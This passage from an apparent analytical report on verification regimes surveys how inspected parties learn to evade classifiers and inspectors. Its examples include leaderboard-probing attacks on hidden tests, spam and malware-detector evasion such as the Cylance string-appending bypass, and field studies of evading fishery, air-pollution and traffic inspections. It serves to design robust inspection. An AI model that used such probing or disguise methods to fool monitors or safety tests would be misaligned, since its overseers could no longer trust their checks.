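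One detector also flagged an honest customer, who was running a standard set of test questions from several accounts, in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged a real extraction campaign. *Caliber* (2026) likewise says that a provider cannot reliably separate extraction from legitimate heavy use. Similarly, a cautious party that checks many variations of its own plans before acting will look to an inspector very much like one searching for a loophole.

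### Wearing out a hidden test

Machine-learning competitions provide some of the best evidence on repeated feedback. On the platform Kaggle, entrants submit answers for a test set whose correct labels the organizers withhold, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. Entrants who keep adjusting their answers to raise their scores begin to overfit, fitting chance features of that test set instead of getting better at the task.

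*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that exploits repeated scoring and requires no skill at the task. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. Each set kept matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages into a higher score.

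With 4,000 hidden labels, each submission the attacker keeps beats chance by only about 0.6 percentage points on average. But if the attacker makes 1,000 random submissions and keeps the 500 or so that beat chance, a vote among them should score about 61% on the leaderboard, though it would get 50% on new questions. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of labels.

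The attack uses only whether each score was above or below half, so it would work just as well against a test that reported one bit. An AI developer could get the same result without intending to cheat, by submitting version after version of a model to a secret safety test and keeping whatever changes pass. After enough rounds, a pass may show only that the model suits that test's questions.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Since an entrant can improve by that margin only a limited number of times, most replies reveal very little. The Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the size of the test set. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 could multiply an ordinary leaderboard's error by 10, but it multiplies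 the Ladder's bound by only about 1.3.

In simulation, the Ladder showed only a small bias under the random-answer attack. Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams and got nearly the same rankings as the original leaderboard. That contest had little overfitting, so the rerun shows that the Ladder did honest entrants little harm. The evidence that it stops gaming comes from the simulation and the proof.

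Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout allows broader questions. An analyst explores one set of data freely and uses a hidden second set, the holdout, only to check whether a finding is real. The analyst receives just a confirmation if the results on the two sets agree, and otherwise gets a number with noise added, which uses up part of a budget. The number of questions the holdout can answer grows exponentially with its size, as long as the number of failed checks stays within roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit on failures as the method's main weakness. A second version of the reusable holdout returns yes-or-no answers and relies on the same counting as the table of flags, because a history with few failures has few possible forms.

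Both remedies would help keep a secret safety test accurate. They would do less for A, because they protect the accuracy of an average, and B is looking for a single violation that the inspector misses. Even if an inspector's miss rate is accurately measured at 4%, it still lets through 4% of violations, and B can keep searching for one of those.

### Budgets, delays, noise and fees

The simplest limit is a query budget, a cap on how many verdicts a party may request. It works best on voluntary checks of drafts, since the treaty requires verdicts on real records. A well-informed party can find a threshold by bisection with ten practice verdicts, so a budget that prevents this would have to be very small. A cap of a few hundred would still seriously hinder the kind of search that took Lowd and Meek thousands of queries.

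Delaying verdicts slows a search in which each step depends on earlier answers. If verdicts arrive once a month, plain bisection takes 10 months instead of an afternoon. But B can submit several records at once. Submitting 31 evenly spaced records narrows the threshold to one of 32 intervals, and a second round divides that interval by 32 again, reaching the same precision in two months. A delay therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the number of records B can submit.

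Batching gives one verdict for a whole group of records, which reduces the information revealed per record but makes a false flag more likely in each verdict. If the inspector wrongly flags 1% of lawful records independently, a batch of 100 lawful records has a 63% chance of containing at least one false flag. An honest party could find the record responsible by having the inspector judge smaller and smaller groups, but that takes about seven more verdicts and reveals much of the information that batching withheld.

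Adding noise means deliberately giving wrong or blurred answers. If the inspector reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, each verdict carries at most 0.53 bits, so B needs about twice as many verdicts. But among 5,000 lawful records, false flags rise from 50 to about 540, and at least one violation in 10 passes by chance. B can also resubmit the same record and go by the majority of the answers. The inspector could prevent this by always giving identical records the same answer, but then B would change a trivial detail each time.

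Noise does less damage when it affects scores instead of official verdicts. *Caliber* proposes that a provider perturb the scores it returns to suspicious users rather than ban those users. Wrongly suspecting a user then does less harm, so the provider can act on weaker evidence. An inspector could similarly perturb its answers to practice queries and keep its official verdicts exact.

Ordinary fees are unlikely to deter anyone. At the prices Tramèr and colleagues list for BigML in 2016, 4,013 queries would have cost between 40 cents and $20. Fees that rise with each resubmission are more promising. If the first resubmission costs 1 unit and the price doubles each time, a 10-verdict search costs 511 units, while an honest party that corrects a record twice pays 3. This works only if the inspector can recognize a resubmission, and B will try to present each draft as a new record. A state that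 expects a decisive military advantage may also be willing to pay 511 units.

All of these limits also make things harder for honest parties:

| Measure | When the party asks why it was flagged | When the party wants to check in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Query budget | Follow-up questions use up verdicts it may need later | It must choose which drafts to check |
| Delay | It may repeat the mistake for weeks before hearing of it | Work waits or goes ahead unchecked |
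| Batching | It doesn't learn which record was at fault | One doubtful draft can hold up the rest |
| Noise | The flag may mean nothing | A pass may be luck |
| Rising fees | Narrowing down the cause becomes expensive | Parties with unusual operations pay most |

Explanations are the hardest thing to provide safely. Pointing to one line in a 100-line log reveals up to 6.6 bits on top of the verdict, and a written paragraph can reveal hundreds. The reusable holdout suggests a compromise in which the inspector gives details only after a failure and counts each one against a budget. An honest party that is rarely flagged would then still get explanations, while one that keeps failing would run out. For advance checks, Kaggle splits its hidden labels in two, so that entrants practice on one part during the competition and are ranked at the end on the other. A treaty could similarly use a practice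 inspector and an official one, although a disguise that fools the first may well fool the second.

### Parties that pool their verdicts

A limit on each party's practice verdicts is weak if the parties share what they learn. Twenty allies with 50 verdicts each have 1,000 between them. Sharing also spreads the risk of being flagged. A party that would risk only one flag needs up to 1,023 verdicts to find the threshold, but ten such parties taking turns can find it with 10 verdicts. In Geary and Gouk's simulations, a hidden rule had lost its advantage after about 100 shared reports.

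*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that keeping the Ladder's error within a fixed limit requires the amount of hidden test data to grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. Blum and Hardt describe a stricter version of the Ladder that compares each new submission with the scores already on the leaderboard, whoever submitted them, so extra accounts bring no extra feedback.

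Bans alone don't stop pooling. When Anthropic shut down a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic it attributes to Alibaba quickly moved to a second group. Finding some of the accounts in a group helps a provider find the rest. In one of Khilar's tests, a provider that already knew 30% of the accounts in a campaign could identify 96% to 100% of the total, though the test assumed ideal alarm thresholds and a known number of accounts.

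States can't create new treaty members the way companies create accounts, but they can file through subsidiaries or compare notes with allies over channels that A never sees. Replacing the model between inspections would make their shared notes less useful if the new version makes different mistakes. A joint budget for all parties would also limit pooling, but a few heavy users could exhaust it and leave a small state unable to check its plans before filing them.

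## Deployment records of spam filters and malware detectors

For more than twenty years, the owners of spam filters and malware detectors have constantly replaced their models and rarely said what changed. The people they are trying to stop have a financial reason to get past them.

### From keyword rules to word counts

Early spam filters blocked messages containing suspicious words such as "unsubscribe". MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) reports that legitimate mail sometimes contains the same words, and that spammers quickly learned to misspell them.

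The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules to filter spam. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) reports that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail.

Graham did better by counting words. The new filter compared about 4,000 spam messages with 4,000 legitimate ones and estimated, for each word, the probability that a message containing it was spam. It classified a new message by the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 50%. On Graham's own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate ones. Graham later noted in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that two research groups had tried similar filters in 1998, but the better of the two caught only 92% of spam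 and wrongly flagged 1.16% of legitimate mail.

Graham's filter combines word probabilities by multiplying odds. A word with a spam probability of 0.99 multiplies the odds of spam by 99, and a word with a probability of 0.05 divides them by 19. Two words at 0.99 give odds of 9,801 to 1. Adding three words at 0.05 divides those odds by 6,859, leaving about 1.4 to 1, or a 59% probability. The filter blocked messages only above 90%, so this one would get through with its sales pitch intact. Many spammers started padding their messages with innocent words.

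Graham asked how well such a filter would hold up "if the spammers knew exactly what you were doing". His answer was to publish the method but train each filter on one person's mail. The name of the programming language Lisp worked almost like a password to Graham's inbox, and a spammer could not know which words would work for everyone else. This defense would not help much when an inspector is trained on B's records, because B knows better than anyone what its ordinary records look like.

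### Retraining every day

Microsoft trained its first spam filter on mail that 20 users had labeled, then left it unchanged for many months. That worked while few people used filters. By the mid-2000s, Microsoft's Hotmail service was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message as spam or good, and its engineers could train a new filter on over a million messages in about an hour.

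Spammers opened their own Hotmail accounts, sent themselves test messages until one got through, and then sent that message in bulk. They adapted to some filtering techniques within a week of deployment, though those techniques had done well on years of old mail.

In 2003, about 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised words by encoding some of their letters. Legitimate mail rarely does this, so the trick was easy to detect, and by 2004 it had disappeared. Over the same period, the share of spam that used a harder-to-detect way of breaking up words rose from 7% to 15%.

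Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. Yet in tests of old and new filters on old and new mail, the mail's age made no real difference. Spammers may have been rotating through tricks without making lasting progress. If so, a filter can stay effective indefinitely with regular updates, but will fall behind within weeks without them.

### Spam as a game

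Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, tried to reduce this manual work with a filter that calculates what the spammer will do. Their game has three steps:

1. The filter scores each message by adding up word weights and takes no account of gaming.
2. The spammer, who knows the weights, finds the cheapest set of changes that gets each message through. A message that gets through is worth 20 units, and each added word takes 1 unit, so the spammer will add up to 20 words.
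3. A new filter looks at each incoming message and works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into it. It adds up the probabilities of those originals and compares the total with the probability that the message is legitimate.

In a test on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 undisguised spam messages and all 481 when a simulated spammer could add words. The new filter missed 93 against the same spammer. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

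The recovery is striking, but it relies on each side knowing the other's incentives and acting as expected. The new filter assumes that spammers will disguise a message whenever it is worth the effort, so it treats a message that looks like plain spam as innocent if disguising it would have been worth the effort. This helped to cut false positives from 2 to 0, but a spammer who sent such messages undisguised would get them through. An inspector built this way could likewise miss violations that the inspected party made no attempt to hide.

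Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue for several rounds, and it never reached a stable state. When the spammer added certain innocent words to every message, the filter stopped counting them as evidence that a message was legitimate. After the spammer dropped the words, the filter counted them again, and the spammer went back to using them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, much as retraining theory predicts when no single model is stable.

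### From the message to the sender

Because spammers could easily change their text, defenders began to judge the sender as well. They shared lists of internet addresses known to send spam and blocked mail from them. Most lists were updated hourly, so some spammers bought enough capacity to send tens of millions of messages from an address before the block took effect. Others rented hijacked home computers, which at least one supplier offered for only $3 per machine per month, so getting a new address was only slightly harder than rewording a message.

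Sender authentication lets a receiving server check that a message came from the domain it names, such as a bank's. The DKIM standard uses a cryptographic signature, while Sender ID checks the sending server against a list published by the domain's owner. When Sender ID came out in 2004, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did, because anyone can register a new domain and authenticate it. A few years later, almost 40% of legitimate mail complied with it.

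Email authentication allows a domain to earn a reputation that others cannot easily use, though it doesn't show that the sender is honest. A spammer can keep registering new domains, but each one starts without a good record. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to authenticate them and keep spam complaints low.

A treaty inspector could use the power and network measurements that Baker and colleagues propose, which would be similarly hard to fake. Reputation would be less useful because, although B has only one identity to protect, it could build up years of clean inspections before the one run that matters.

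### Today's filters and machine-written mail

Google said in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At that volume, a miss rate of 0.1% would let about 15 million through each day. Google can count only the misses that somebody notices.

Spammers now use language models to write their messages. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) describes a study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks. By April 2025, AI had written at least 51% of the spam in the study's sample and about 14% of the messages that impersonate a business contact to commit fraud. The researchers calibrated their detection methods on mail sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, almost none of which was written by language models.

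Senders seem to be testing different wordings to see which evade defenses and attract clicks, according to Digital Terminal's *Over Half of Spam Emails Are Now AI-Generated, Barracuda Research Reveals*. So far they have mostly polished their text and kept their old tactics. Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, reports that Asaf Cidon, who co-led the study, was not worried as long as the spam remained text.

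That may be right, but the study can't settle it because the sample includes only malicious messages that Barracuda had detected. If AI does help spam evade detection, the most successful messages are missing from the data.

### Why random tests flatter a malware detector

Tests of malware detectors have a similar problem. Researchers usually collect several years of files, set some aside at random for testing and train on the rest. The detector therefore trains on some files that appeared after files in its test. Since malware comes in families, a single later example in the training data can help the detector recognize earlier members of the same family.

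*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested malware detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. It scored them by F1, which is high only when a detector catches a large share of the malware and a large share of the apps it flags are malware. When the test apps were chosen at random, the detectors Drebin and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83. When trained only on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

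The proportion of malware in the test also affects a detector's score. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of good apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malware, it catches 90 and wrongly flags 45, for an F1 of 0.77. If 900 are malware, it catches 810 and wrongly flags 5, which raises F1 to 0.94 although the detector is no better. With 90% malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 in the random test and 0.96 in the properly ordered one, so its decline barely showed. Treaty violations would presumably make up much less than 10% of records, so a test set made up largely of staged violations would similarly overstate a detector's performance.

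*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, covered detectors that were trained on apps from 2014 and tested through the end of 2018. Drebin's average F1 was 0.75 in the first three months, 0.62 at the end of the first year and 0.41 at the end of the second. It later recovered to 0.55 for one quarter, but fell to 0.14 in the last. The deep learning detector that had held up best over two years in the original study did no better than Drebin over four.

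Retraining helped a great deal, and it didn't require labeling every app. Pendlebury and colleagues had the detector pick the apps it was least sure about each month, added their correct labels and retrained it. They cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 files a day, which gives these workloads for Drebin:

| Apps labeled over two years | Days of labeling | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
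| None | 0 | 0.58 |
| 709 | 9 | 0.71 |
| 3,589 | 45 | 0.78 |
| 17,989 | 225 | 0.82 |
| 71,988 (all) | 900 | 0.82 |

Nine days of work recovered more than half of the possible gain. The method requires someone who can find out what the uncertain apps really do. With an inspector that gives only answers, A could not look at the uncertain records. The method also would not select a disguise good enough to get a confident pass.

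### The files that every product missed

Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) assembled a newer test, *EMBER2024*, from more than 3.2 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024. Their detector, trained on the first 52 weeks of files and tested on the last 12, caught 94.5% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files. Its performance held up well over the 12 test weeks.

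Joyce and colleagues also collected 6,315 malicious files that initially went undetected on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with roughly 70 antivirus products. At least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each file. They scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that ranks every malicious file above every harmless one. The general detector scored 0.997 on the ordinary test but 0.57 on the initially undetected files.

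Part of that drop occurred because this measure falls when malware is rare. About 2% of the files in the harder test were malicious, compared with half in the ordinary test. But rarity can't explain most of the drop. The detector still scored 0.90 in another test where under 1% of the files were malicious, all from 75 families absent from the training data. Performance also fell clearly on a measure that does not depend on rarity. The detector ranked a random malicious file above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time in the ordinary test and 95.4% of the time with the harder files, so ranking mistakes were about 15 times as common.

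The ordinary test was also a poor guide to which detector would do better on the harder files. On Android apps in the ordinary test, a detector trained only on Android files scored 0.988, compared with 0.974 for the general detector. On the initially undetected apps, it scored only 0.24, compared with 0.76 for the general detector. Only 256 apps were in this group, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, two states that chose the inspector with the best score on staged violations could end up with the one that is worse at detecting disguised violations.

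### The Cylance episode

In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that someone with a private copy of a deployed malware detector could learn to evade it. They took apart CylancePROTECT, a BlackBerry-owned antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs on customers' computers, and studied how it reached its scores. They found that adding certain text to a malicious program, without rewriting the program itself, usually made the product classify it as harmless.

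SecurityWeek reports that a bypass of Cylance's antivirus products succeeded over 83% of the time in tests on 384 malicious files, including many well-known kinds of malware. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (CERT Coordination Center, 2019) reports success rates of about 85% from the researchers and 50% from the vendor. Even at 50%, an attacker would need only two attempts on average. Finding the bypass took expertise, but unsophisticated attackers could then use it.

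Cylance had combined several models and made some unusual design choices so that its product would recognize trusted software. According to CERT, the attack exploited the product's heavy reliance on a particular set of strings. Combining models therefore gave little protection against it, and a feature meant to avoid false flags may have helped make the attack possible. A treaty inspector that learned to scrutinize familiar commercial workloads less could have the same problem.

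The researchers published on July 18 without giving the vendor time to prepare a fix, though they withheld some details. BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the problem but disputed that it was universal, saying the technique bypassed one component in certain circumstances. By July 21, the company had corrected the scoring on its own servers and begun sending a patch to customers automatically.

According to CERT, the vendor added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. BlackBerry also asked SE Labs, an independent testing firm, to examine the new version (BlackBerry, *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated*, 2019).

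CERT expected the patch to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but it thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering. BlackBerry (2019) called such models "living models" that need periodic retraining, and said its own were in their sixth generation. Periodic retraining is a reasonable answer from a vendor that can release a new version whenever it likes, but it is less reassuring for a treaty whose parties might approve one model and expect it to last for years.

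### How long a fixed detector lasts

A detector's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its initial performance, varies widely. Drebin's F1 first fell below half its starting level a little over two years after training, although it later recovered for a while. Retraining it every month, an interval much shorter than that half-life, kept its average F1 over four years at 0.79, compared with 0.50 without updates.

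Windows and PDF malware changed more slowly in the extended *TESSERACT*. A Windows detector trained on three months of files averaged an F1 of 0.80 over the next 21 months, and a PDF detector averaged 0.97, though only over ten weeks. By contrast, Hotmail's filters needed new data within weeks. Cylance's detector worked well until someone found text that, when added to malware, caused it to miss at least half of the altered malware. The vendor took three days to respond.

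A yearly update might keep up with gradual change, but not with a general weakness, which doesn't reduce performance gradually and so has no useful half-life.

### Deliberate evasion and ordinary change

These declines reflect both evasion and changes that would have happened anyway. As Android adds new functions and app makers adopt them, both good and bad apps come to differ from those of 2014. Drebin and MaMaDroid were research detectors that few malware writers had reason to study, so their decline probably owes more to changes in Android and the general turnover of malware than to anyone targeting them. The extended *TESSERACT* likewise attributes the slower change in Windows malware partly to the longer development cycle of Windows.

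The initially undetected files in EMBER2024 are better evidence of evasion. They came from all 64 weeks, including those that supplied the training data, so the passage of time does not explain why the detector performed poorly on them. But some may have escaped detection simply because they were unusual. Joyce and colleagues also labeled a file harmless if no antivirus product flagged it on the later scan, so the detector would be scored as correct for passing malware that every product still missed.

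The clearest signs of deliberate evasion come from timing. Spammers targeting Hotmail dropped the letter-encoding trick shortly after filters began to detect it, which strongly suggests that they were watching the filters. A could test for a similar response by announcing a change to the inspector and comparing B's records before and after. However, an honest B might also change its records to avoid false flags, and B could not respond to a secret update until the inspector's verdicts changed.

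The distinction matters for repairs because, as Dalvi and colleagues explain, methods that adjust to gradual change don't account for changes that the model itself provokes. If B's companies have simply moved to smaller sites, retraining the inspector on newer data should fix it. If B moved because the inspector overlooks small sites, retraining may only prompt B to move again.

### Differences from a treaty inspector

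Spam filters can succeed without catching every message because spammers need to make a profit. Graham estimated that at most 15 people responded to every million spam messages, so blocking most of the messages could make sending them unprofitable. Spammers also have to reuse a successful disguise many times, so filters can look for near-copies of messages that users have reported. B may need only one forbidden run and never has to repeat the disguise.

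Spammers can also retry almost for free by opening another account, whereas B can retry safely only on a private copy, as the Cylance researchers did.

The defenders' greatest advantage is that they eventually learn about many of their mistakes, because users report spam, victims notice infections, and other antivirus companies share what they find. Without such reports, A would not know when its inspector needed an update or which records to train it on.

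Even if A found a weakness, it could not act as freely as BlackBerry. If the treaty gave B 60 days to examine each new version, a repair that took BlackBerry three days would take A about nine weeks, and B's disguise would still work during that time. B could also compare the two versions to learn which weakness A had found. A secret update would avoid both problems, if cryptographic proofs could replace enough of B's examination for B to accept it.

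## Field studies of inspected people and firms

Field experiments can show what the same people would have done without inspection, which records from spam filters and malware detectors rarely do. Researchers randomly assign people to different kinds of inspection and then measure their conduct without their knowledge. The results show how fast people learn an inspector's habits and what they do once they know them.

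### The Chilean hake ban

Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. Most hake reaches consumers through outdoor markets, where vendors travel between neighborhoods in groups called circuits. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes a trial conducted with Chile's fisheries agency in September 2015, covering 106 circuits. The agency inspected 83 circuits and did not inspect the other 23. Vendors caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

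The researchers randomized two features of the inspections:

- *Predictability:* in 39 circuits, inspectors kept to a consistent schedule, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at 9 a.m. In the other 44, the researchers changed the days from week to week.
- *Frequency:* 34 circuits had two inspections a week and 49 had one.

About half of all the circuits also had a campaign of letters, flyers and posters telling consumers about the ban.

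To find out what vendors were really selling, the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers trained to look like ordinary customers. The shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls and asked for hake even when none was on display. The inspectors did not know about the study, and the shoppers did not know which markets were being inspected.

Illegal sales fell that month even in markets with no inspections and no campaign, where the share of stalls offering hake dropped by 36 percentage points. Inspections reduced it further, by these amounts:

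| Type of inspection | Extra fall in stalls selling any hake | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 6.0 points | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable | 19.2 points | 9.4 |
| Twice a week | 7.0 points | 9.5 |
| Once a week | 16.2 points | 9.0 |

The difference between predictable and unpredictable inspections is statistically significant (p = 0.036). The difference between the two frequencies could easily be due to chance (p = 0.280), so the trial is only suggestive evidence that fewer inspections work better.

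Inspections also changed how vendors sold hake. In markets with inspections but no consumer campaign, open sales of fresh hake fell by 17.8 points more than in the untreated markets. Sales of hake in any form fell by only 13.0 points more, which is not statistically significant. Some vendors hid the fish in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed it was frozen fish they had bought legally in August, which inspectors tended to accept. Many admitted to the shoppers that the fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake.

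An official who counted only the fish on display would have overestimated how well the inspections worked. The shoppers' results are also limited, because the shoppers recorded whether a stall sold hake but not how much, and they could not observe bribes.

### A model in which each visit teaches

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the results with a model in which each inspection deters sales by making the vendor expect more inspections, but also makes hiding easier by showing the vendor how inspectors work.

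Let v be the profit from selling hake, F the fine and p the vendor's estimate of the chance of an inspection that day. Hiding the fish costs c and fools an inspector with probability h, which rises with the number of past inspections. The vendor picks the best of three payoffs:

- selling openly: v − p × F
- selling from hiding: v − p × (1 − h) × F − c
- not selling: 0

The vendor updates p by counting. If the vendor starts out as though it had seen one inspection in ten days, then after n more days with k inspections its estimate is (1 + k)/(10 + n). With invented values of v = 1, F = 5 and c = 0.1, a vendor might go through these stages:

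| Days so far | Inspections so far | p | h | Selling openly | Selling from hiding | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.40 | Sell openly |
| 5 | 3 | 27% | 10% | −0.33 | −0.30 | Don't sell |
| 10 | 6 | 35% | 60% | −0.75 | 0.20 | Sell from hiding |

A vendor who can't hide the fish stops selling once p exceeds 20%, as the standard deterrence condition predicts for these stakes. That condition treats the probability of detection as fixed, but in this model inspections reduce it.

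The shoppers' reports fit this account. Vendors under frequent and infrequent inspection behaved alike at first, but by the end of the month those inspected more often were selling more hake. By then, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were hiding or freezing it, and after a fourth inspection nearly all were. In untreated markets, about 4% of vendors within 10 kilometers of an inspected market hid or froze hake, while none farther away did, so some vendors may have learned these tactics without being inspected.

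This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the researchers had not specified their tests of learning in advance. The rising share of hidden sales may also overstate how much vendors learned. When a vendor who sells openly stops selling, that share rises even if none of the remaining vendors has changed.

In the researchers' simulation, frequent inspections did worse for part of the month but better in the long run, so the model does not imply that fewer inspections are always better. Once vendors have learned all they can, further inspections still threaten a fine but teach them nothing more. If B holds a published inspector's weights, it can reach that point before the first official inspection, so A would gain little by inspecting less often. Inspecting less often makes more sense when the inspector is hidden and B has to learn from its verdicts.

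In the model, predictable inspections fail because vendors learn which market the officials visit and sell freely in the others. In the field, vendors inspected in several markets on different days cut their late-month sales by 9 points more than vendors always inspected in one place on the same weekday. The agency chose the markets partly for convenience, so this comparison was not random. In the model, as in Lazear's argument about speeding patrols, an agency with too few inspectors to deter sales in every market does better in the long run by concentrating on one.

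The Chilean government later expanded its consumer campaigns and made its inspections less predictable, according to J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*. The campaign alone had reduced sales of any hake by about 13 points. Vendors who faced only the campaign did not hide or freeze their fish, since hiding fish can help a vendor evade an inspector but also keeps customers from buying it.

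### Air monitors on a published calendar

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses air monitors to judge whether counties meet its limits on fine particles. Many monitors used to run only one day in six, on a calendar the EPA published before each year began. Little else that affects air quality follows a six-day cycle, so any regular difference between monitored and unmonitored days is probably a response to the calendar.

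In *Unwatched Pollution*, the economist Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 monitoring sites. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. This gap did not appear around monitors that ran every day or monitors for pollutants without a legal limit, and it disappeared where a monitor closed.

The gap was much larger than average, at more than 7%, when the previous month's readings were above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic meter, and it was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. If ground-level pollution differed by the same 7% all year, a monitor reading of 14.9 would correspond to a true average of about 15.8, which is over the limit.

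After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days it would have been running and hardly changed on other days. This suggests that polluters had been cutting emissions on monitored days without polluting more later to compensate. In the terms of strategic classification, these cuts were a real improvement, though limited to those days.

Local governments probably helped lower pollution on monitored days. They face penalties when a county breaches the limit, and they can warn residents to drive less and save energy when they expect bad air. Such warnings were about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. The gaps between monitored and unmonitored days also tended to be large in counties with many wood-products plants, which usually have spare capacity and can shift production between days more easily than power plants can. This supports the theory's prediction that parties game an inspector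 more when they have more to gain and can adjust more easily.

The satellite passed over once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measured the whole column of air above a site. Its measurements could not show which factory had cut back, or whether anyone had asked the factory to do so.

Zou found almost no gap at sites that ran one day in three, and suggested that doubling the frequency of monitoring might be enough. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) casts some doubt on this. Using data from 2014 to 2020, it estimates that pollution was about 9% higher on the off-days of one-in-three sites, while its result for one-in-six sites was inconclusive. But its national analysis did not adjust for weather, season or wildfires. The EPA said its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those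 analyses with the inspector general. Zou's design is more convincing, though the study covers an earlier period.

The inspector general's office also found pollution about 4% higher when monitors meant to run every day were off. These outages follow no published schedule, but the state and local agencies that operate the monitors can schedule maintenance for days when they expect bad air. The office found no proof that any agency had done this. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that appeared to be shut down strategically around pollution alerts. In theoretical models of inspection, the inspected party usually cannot switch the inspector off. B may be able to do so if the inspector runs in B's data center and B is responsible for its power and repairs.

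Live monitor readings can help a polluter avoid detection as much as a known monitoring schedule can. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, Texas gave a company air readings at five-minute intervals in 2017. A national media organization later reported allegations that the company had used them to adjust its emissions and keep a nearby monitor's readings down. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access but withdrew it after it also received an allegation.

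The EPA stopped posting its monitoring calendar in December 2024 and now gives it only to agencies and others that need it. Polluters may still learn the dates, because local agencies have their own reasons to want clean readings. Zou had raised the same doubt about drawing random dates at the start of the year. If the monitors still run at regular intervals, anyone who learns one date can work out the rest. Random dates at short notice would be safer, but technicians have to visit these monitors to collect filters. An AI inspector reading digital records would not need those visits.

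### Fixed and rotating checkpoints

Before 2010, police in the Indian state of Rajasthan hardly ever tested drivers for alcohol. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run with the police across 223 stations in 2010 and 2011. Police chiefs first ranked the three best places in their area to catch drunk drivers. Some stations always set up their checkpoint at the best place, while others moved theirs at random among all three. A control group ran no crackdown. The checkpoints operated from 7 to 10 p.m., one to three times a week, for one to three months.

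During the crackdown and the 90 days after it, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths at night by 25% across all the stations with checkpoints. Banerjee and colleagues' abstract gives these figures for rotating checkpoints alone, but in their results, rotating checkpoints reduced accidents by 35% and deaths by 36%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths, which were rarer.

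Drivers learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. The more often police returned to the same place, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there each night. The number caught did not decline when the checkpoints rotated.

The researchers also asked stations to run one last checkpoint at the second-best place. Compared with control areas, police caught 63% fewer drunk drivers where checkpoints had rotated and 32% fewer where they had stayed at the best place, even though police had never checked the second road in those areas before. Drivers there could have switched to that road safely had they known the plan, but they seem to have taken a checkpoint on one road as a sign that police might be on others too. This effect lasted only about 39 days, and many stations never carried out the last check.

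The drivers did not know the odds of being checked, which gave the police some extra deterrence. Inspection theory usually assumes that the inspected party knows the odds. Banerjee and colleagues estimated what drivers believed and used this to simulate other campaigns. For drivers with those beliefs, the best campaign lasted 100 days and aimed to convince them that police were checking every road. For drivers who already knew the police's strategy, the best campaign lasted 20 days and put 90% of the checkpoints on the favorite road. Parties to a treaty that publishes its inspection odds are more like the second group, so the success of rotation in Rajasthan may not carry over to them.

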